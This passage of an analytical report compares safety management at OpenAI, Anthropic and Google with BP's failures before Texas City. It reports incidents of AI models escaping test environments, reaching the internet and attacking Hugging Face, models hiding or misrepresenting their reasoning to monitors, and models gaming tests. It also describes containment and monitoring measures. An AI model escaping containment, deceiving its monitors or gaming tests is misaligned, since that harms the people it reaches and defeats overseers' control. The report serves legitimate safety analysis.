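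The closing of Superalignment is the best documented because Jan Leike, one of its leaders, explained publicly why he had resigned. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that OpenAI had come to put products ahead of safety. Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He was in a good position to know, though he had just lost an argument with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities.

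Some of the people who worked on safety left on their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up" and did not think they had coordinated their departures. He had left four months earlier, so he probably got the later part of his count from former colleagues. John Schulman, a cofounder who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic the same month.

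When Miles Brundage, the head of AGI Readiness, resigned that October, he announced that OpenAI's new chief economist would take over the team's economic research. Fortune (2024) reported that he did not specify where the rest of the staff would go. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI closed the team, but not how much of its work survived.

A company can also hire new people after closing a team. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness, a senior post running its system for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he held the job for about five months.

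### OpenAI's reorganization in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led its alignment work, and made her vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group for two years, left the company. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head and reported to Glaese. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

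Chen's argument is much like Pichai's in 2024. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can do little except ask for a delay, whereas one that works with researchers from the start can change how they train it. Critics quoted by TNW worried about independence, since a safety leader who reports to the head of research may find it harder to delay a model that the research group wants to release. Both points are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on whether the safety leader can take an objection to someone above the head of research.

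The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement to TNW on 18 August, saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. TNW acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article about the report.

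There is little doubt that OpenAI divided the work by subject. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams took it over, and CTech described OpenAI as redistributing it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether what remains is still a team. According to OpenAI's reply, Jain is responsible for all of the work, which weakens TNW's objection that nobody had the whole picture any longer. It is less clear whether she has the time and authority to act on what she sees.

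The change attracted attention mainly because of its timing. During tests, OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts many AI models. According to CTech, OpenAI divided the Preparedness work only days after disclosing the incident. TNW reported that the escape had gone on for months before anyone noticed. Most of it must have happened while Preparedness was still a separate team, so the old structure had not caught it either.

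In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, whose hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported a pause in training and new security rules after the attack. Someone at OpenAI could evidently still stop work on a model after the reorganization, but the company did not say who made the decision, so the decision is weak evidence about how well the new safety structure works.

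OpenAI described the reorganization as streamlining. It was preparing to go public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to drop "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year, and Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left in 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly, to a rate of more than $40 billion a year, so a lack of revenue does not seem to explain the changes, though a company about to go public may still want to look lean.

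OpenAI also has formal rules about risk that do not depend on any one team. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks under Californian and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. A separate Safety Advisory Group reviews risks, but OpenAI's leaders can overrule it. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* praised OpenAI's use of outside testers and urged it to remove the leaders' power to overrule the group. The leaders could also have set aside the assessments of a strong Preparedness team.

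### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders cannot see what these companies spend on safety. The most specific public figure is OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power, and no one outside the company could check whether it kept that promise. The known staff numbers, which are Google's 90 people, Mission Alignment's seven and the fall from 30 to 16 that Kokotajlo reported, cover different kinds of work at different times, so they cannot show whether the number of safety staff at AI developers is rising or falling.

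The number of safety incidents is also unknown. People learned of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI disclosed it, and a company could choose not to disclose that a model misbehaved if it harmed no one outside the company. A rise in reported incidents after a merger would be hard to interpret, because the merged company might be reporting a larger share of them.

It is also unclear whether any of these companies reviewed the risks of a reorganization before carrying it out. Hassabis did not mention a review when he announced changes in 2023, nor did Pichai in 2024 or 2026. Reviews may still have taken place, since companies rarely publish them. At BP, investigators needed internal records to establish that managers had skipped theirs.

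More of OpenAI's records may become public. According to TNW, 42 state attorneys general are investigating the company and have sent it a subpoena covering its internal policies, advertising and user data. OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and US law will require it to publish a description of its business and the main risks to investors before it sells shares. The subpoena could produce documents that OpenAI did not write for the public, though neither process is designed to find out whether a reorganization weakened a safety team.

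## Which of BP's failures recur at AI developers and which do not

Much of the newest evidence about safety management at AI developers comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in the second half of 2026. This evidence can show whether the failures that followed BP's merger also happen at AI developers, and whether they can happen without a merger. It cannot show that mergers make AI more dangerous, because neither company had merged with another AI laboratory.

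The table lists six of those failures, what would reveal each one at an AI developer, and how strong the public evidence is. "Documented" means the company or a named witness has confirmed the main facts. "Suggested" means the evidence is indirect or comes from unnamed people. "Contrary" means the evidence indicates that the failure has not recurred. "Absent" means only that no public evidence settles the question.

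| Failure | What happened at BP | What would reveal it at an AI developer | AI record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost targets without a safety review | Executives ordered a 25 percent cut in 1999 | A savings target or deadline that affects safety work, with no earlier assessment | Contrary for money; suggested for time and computing power |
| Dispersal of a central safety group | One adviser replaced Amoco's process safety group | Tasks that nobody took over, or specialists who can no longer reach the people who decide | Documented at OpenAI, with a central body remaining; mixed at Google |
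| Rapid turnover of responsible leaders | Texas City had nine plant managers from 1997 | Several short tenures in one safety post, with the same work unfinished after each | Short tenures documented at OpenAI; unfinished work absent |
| Reliance on the wrong indicator | Injury rates fell while leaks rose | Leaders trusting a reassuring measure while a more direct one gets worse | Suggested |
| Bad news lost on the way up | A 2004 safety report to the chief executive left out three deaths | A warning in a team's report that is missing from what executives read | Suggested |
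| Reorganization without an organizational change review | Managers discussed safety only informally | Internal records of a reorganization with no safety assessment from before it | Absent |

### Money, time and computing power

BP's 1999 order took money from inspection, engineering and training. OpenAI, by contrast, recently shifted resources to safety and paused training of its most advanced models after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Its new monitoring required about 20 percent more computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had little computing power to spare. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its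 $200 ChatGPT plan because its Astra model was using so much capacity.

OpenAI also had a written rule that affected the decision to slow down. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that Astra might have reached that level in hacking. In its 1999 order, BP told refineries not to endanger their equipment but set no level of staffing or maintenance at which the cuts had to stop.

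All of this spending came after a serious incident, though, when almost any company would do more for safety, as BP did when it rebuilt its safety organization after the explosion. How a company treats safety before an incident is a better test, and the main evidence for that period is Leike's complaint in 2024 that his team at OpenAI had struggled to get computing power.

A deadline can also weaken safety work without reducing its budget. If a company brings a launch forward by three weeks, its safety team might keep all its staff and money but have to drop the tests that take longest. Similarly, the day before the Texas City explosion, a supervisor stopped the alarm checks because the unit was starting up. That decision is probably a closer parallel for AI developers than the 25 percent cut, because AI developers compete heavily on speed and Google gave faster work as a main reason for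 its 2023 merger.

Safety teams can fall behind even while they grow. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the pace of Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. If the pace has doubled, a two-month safety test now covers as much progress as a four-month test did before. AI tools may also speed up safety research, which would make the problem smaller, but nobody has published a comparable estimate of that speedup.

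Some evidence suggests that developers will give up time for safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the company had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security. Employees told Mills that they still feared executives would choose profits over safety. The case that developers compromise safety under time pressure would be much stronger with a record of a particular test that a company had dropped to meet a deadline.

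### Central teams and their leaders

In July 2026, OpenAI divided the work of its Preparedness team by subject, which looks a lot like BP's disbanding of Amoco's process safety group. But OpenAI kept its Safety Advisory Group, a central body with no equivalent at BP in 1999. The group consists of leaders from across the company, and a board committee oversees what top executives do with its advice.

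In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages, namely research, use by employees, and release. The model and its safeguards must both undergo a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The advisory group may check decisions at each stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article on the document.

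OpenAI spread out the people who analyze catastrophic risks but kept decisions about those risks central. This is much better than BP's arrangement, which relied on a single adviser who had no part in budget decisions. It could still fail if specialists in hacking, biology and self-improving AI each judge the risk in their own field tolerable and nobody assesses the combined risk. Whether that happens depends mostly on Jain, the interim head of safety, to whom they all report.

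Google did the opposite of BP in 2024 by moving its responsibility teams into the merged laboratory, then reportedly moved about 90 people out again in 2026. People disagree about whether moving safety staff closer to the people who build models protects anyone. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues for more separation, citing NASA, whose safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The paper recommends giving AI safety teams separate reporting lines and the power to delay a release without being overruled by managers who are under pressure to launch.

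Texas City had this problem in 2000, when its process safety group reported to the manager of inspections, whose work it had to check. But BP's larger reorganization left process safety staff far from the refinery's decisions without giving them more power over those decisions. Google's staff moved closer to the laboratory's decisions in 2024 and may have gained some independence from the laboratory in 2026, so neither move really repeats what BP did. The 2026 move could come to resemble BP's reorganization if the team loses access to new models, as some people inside Google fear.

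Leadership turnover looks worse at OpenAI than at BP. OpenAI's last head of preparedness held the job for about five months, while Texas City's refinery managers usually lasted more than a year. However, BP's turnover was dangerous largely because postponed work could take years to cause harm. An AI model can go from training to release in months, so a safety leader is more likely to still be in the job when a shortcut causes trouble, although five months is short even by that standard.

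OpenAI has no publicly known equivalent of the refinery's relief valve study, which one manager after another left unfinished. BP's managers left because the company moved them to other jobs, whereas some of OpenAI's safety leaders resigned and criticized the company. Their departures may have been as much a sign of an existing disagreement about safety as a cause of weaker safety work.

### Measures that stop working

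AI developers judge how dangerous a model is partly by testing it. A test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, because it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Anthropic's best tests of whether AI could automate its research had reached that point by the summer of 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment of its own risks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

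The level display at Texas City had a similar limit, since it could not measure above about 9 feet. The board operator trusted the display, whereas Anthropic knew its tests had reached their limit. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though apparently with less confidence than before.

Anthropic's public account of that risk was more reassuring than its internal assessment. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Brinsa reported METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative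 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was literally correct if the speed-up was 1.97, but the measurements were far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR later analysed benchmark scores and estimated that the rate of progress had changed by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on its assumptions about task difficulty.

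The parallel with BP's injury rates is limited because BP's executives relied on a measure of the wrong hazard, while Anthropic measured the right thing imprecisely and gave the public the more comforting side of an uncertain result. Anthropic's informal employee polls would have been a much more misleading measure. Employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

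A closer parallel is Anthropic's failure to notice that a safeguard was off. The company uses classifiers, which are programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, they did not run on some traffic from contractors, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This does not show that any contractor asked for such help. Failures of this kind led Hopkins to recommend that companies measure whether their safeguards work. A regular check on whether the classifiers were running should have found the gap within days.

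AI developers also have a problem that refineries do not. A faulty level transmitter stays faulty in the same way, but a measure of an AI model's behavior can get worse because the developer keeps training the model against it. Developers often reward models in training for passing tests, and a capable model may learn to pass without doing what the test was meant to check. Researchers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but Mills's sources said that some advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

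### Bad news inside the company

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

The number of people makes the account hard to dismiss, but it does not show that warnings failed to reach executives. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. He had also raised a joint pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui. Executives may have heard the warnings and disagreed about what to do. This happened at BP in late 2004, when the head of Texas City asked for safety funding and got only part of it. Better reporting does not help employees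 whose superiors have already heard them, so refused warnings need a different remedy from warnings that never arrive.

OpenAI has recently made it easier for employees to report problems. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that it was introducing an internal process in September that lets any employee propose that the company publish an incident. The Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. Texas City's managers, by contrast, investigated none of the three serious releases from the blowdown drum under BP's ownership. But the Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own leaders, so the process doesn't guarantee an independent decision.

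An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how quickly a company can learn of a problem when it monitors for one. A research model that OpenAI was training to use search gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

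OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But most of the delay in September came before anyone stopped the job, so faster equipment would help only if someone gave the order sooner. It would be useful to know who had the authority to give the order and why it took more than two hours.

People also need to feel safe reporting their own mistakes. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies to AI the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents. One of her lessons is that blame discourages the learning that prevents accidents. The paper recommends investigating risky actions separately from performance reviews. BP handled this badly when it dismissed six workers and supervisors soon after the explosion. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adds that protection from retaliation is particularly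 important at AI developers, because employees may discover a new danger by accident.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on their leaders' commitments to managing risk. Anthropic and xAI each got 50 percent, and Google DeepMind and Meta each got 10 percent. On a separate measure, Microsoft got 75 percent for channels that let people report concerns anonymously and protect them from retaliation. These scores cover what companies have written down, which is a poor guide to what they do. Texas City, for example, had a written policy on organizational change that would have scored well.

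### Reviews before a reorganization

OpenAI's review before each stage amounts to management of change for a model about to enter a setting where it can do more damage. For example, when employees start using a model for their own work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI treats this as a large increase in risk and requires more tests before allowing it.

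However, the published stages cover changes to models, not changes to the organization that looks after them. OSHA's rule for refineries had the same gap. Suppose OpenAI's monitoring alerts the security team whenever a model reaches the internet, and a reorganization then cuts the night shift from four people to one. The model and the software have not changed, so the model could still pass a review even though the safeguard is much weaker.

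Outsiders still do not know whether OpenAI or Google reviewed its own reorganizations. With fairly little effort, a company could publish a short list of what a closed team had done and who would do each task afterward, without revealing anything about its models.

### Hazards with and without a known fix

In 2005 engineers already knew how to prevent most of what went wrong at Texas City. A flare, an automatic shutdown and a safer place for the trailers were ordinary measures that other refineries used. Some AI hazards have no such remedy. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Mills's sources said that researchers had no technical way to control the most advanced models. Some thought they would find one, while others thought companies should stop training new models.

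This difference matters less for the incidents of 2026 than one might expect. In July, OpenAI's models used an internal service for storing software components to exchange messages and reach the internet. In September, a model got out through a badly configured system for looking up internet addresses. Some Anthropic models got unauthorized access during tests after someone accidentally left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Security engineers know how to correct all of these faults. Anthropic's missing filters were also an ordinary oversight.

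The faults are more dangerous with AI because a capable model, unlike liquid in a refinery tower, may search for them. OpenAI has responded with several separate barriers, including restricted permissions, virtual machines and a network cut off from the internet. It also uses its strongest models to look for ways out. Independent barriers follow the same principle as the CSB's recommendation that refineries keep emergency shutdowns separate from their normal controls.

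When a safety problem has no known fix, the authority to stop matters more than the size of the budget. BP could have bought a flare, so a shortage of money helps explain why it had none. An AI developer with plenty of money may still have to decide whether to use a model it cannot fully control. Cost cutting is therefore likely to explain less about a future AI accident than about Texas City, and a lack of authority among the people responsible for safety may explain more.

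Stopping a model's release also does less than shutting down a refinery unit, because employees may keep using the model. Some of the people Mills interviewed wanted to reserve future models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Researchers were comparing AI developers with dangerous industries well before 2026. Barkett and colleagues make one of the most direct comparisons, using the Challenger disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. They borrow the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance", which means coming to accept a departure from safe practice because nothing bad has happened yet. Texas City's operators did this when they overfilled the tower in most of its earlier startups.

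The paper identifies four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organizational structures that keep warnings from spreading, and oversight that loses its independence. It argues that all four are already present in AI. Its evidence is strongest for oversight, since developers largely write and apply their own safety policies. Its evidence is weaker for the claim that people arguing for caution now have to prove their case. OpenAI halted training in August partly because of preliminary evidence about Astra, which suggests that developers sometimes choose caution without proof.

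A larger weakness is that all three cases are disasters. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry examined, including oil, aviation and health care. So AI developers probably have them too. But if nearly every company has them, finding them at OpenAI does little to predict whether OpenAI will have a catastrophe. BP's five refineries faced similar pressure from the same executives, and some coped much better than others.

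Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that older ideas about safety still apply to AI. Accidents come from the way people, incentives and technology interact, they say, so the novelty of one component matters little. An accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. A model's good score on a safety test therefore cannot establish that the whole system is safe, any more than a successful test of a single valve can. They want AI companies to have senior safety posts and to reward people who persistently look for faults.

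They also reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and think talk of hypothetical future systems distracts from present harms. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes the dangers of future systems seriously but, like them, recommends a strong safety culture. It notes that NASA launched Challenger without pressure from competitors, so slowing the race between AI companies would not be enough to make them careful.

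The more convincing doubts are about how exact the comparison can be. Companies in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them a long-term goal. The company thinks it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI because each new level of ability brings behavior that is difficult to foresee. Refinery engineers can calculate how much liquid a drum will hold, but they also overlook things. Safety reviewers at Texas City had dismissed the overfilling of the tower as not credible.

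The comparison with Texas City can therefore help inspectors decide what to ask when they judge an AI developer, but it cannot show how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses safety engineering in this way. It recommends that auditors check whether a company has the right policies and whether it looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an accident.

### What outside investigators can see

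METR probably had a closer view of an AI developer's research in 2026 than any other outside body. Its position at Anthropic was more like the Baker Panel's at BP than the CSB's.

| | CSB at BP | Baker Panel at BP | METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could compel evidence | Yes | No | No |
| Controlled what it published | Yes | Yes | Controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove confidential evidence |
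| When it investigated | After the explosion | After the explosion | Without waiting for a disaster |

METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and it interviewed researchers, but it did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help its competitors. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on a question its own staff disagreed about. The CSB, by contrast, published enough for outsiders to recalculate the level in the tower.

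Anthropic does not always use this power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, so there was less to remove.

OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations, including METR, that will work on OpenAI's premises and examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover disputes, conversations with employees and publication. Like the Norwegian regulator's review of BP Amoco's job cuts, these assessments could reveal much more than a visit after an accident. But their stated subjects do not include how reorganizations affect safety teams.

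California law requires some AI developers to share certain safety information with outsiders. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. These larger companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

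Most incidents that the act defines as critical involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One exception is a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A company may therefore not have to report a near miss, although near misses were some of the best warnings at Texas City. The act does more to get bad news to a company's leaders. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and must normally pass those reports to directors and senior officers every quarter. BP had no comparable duty when its 2004 safety report left out the deaths at Texas City.

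The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. It also lets the European Commission demand documents and conduct its own evaluations of models, powers that are closer to the CSB's. A voluntary code to help companies comply with the act calls for them to assign responsibility for these risks and provide enough staff and money to manage them.

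The US federal government also reviews new models, but Axios reported in August 2026 that these reviews were voluntary and that the details were not public. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules and supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Better auditors would help, but neither the California act nor the European one explicitly requires an organizational change review. An AI developer can still merge with a competitor or break up a safety team without first showing a regulator how the change would affect its control of its most dangerous models.
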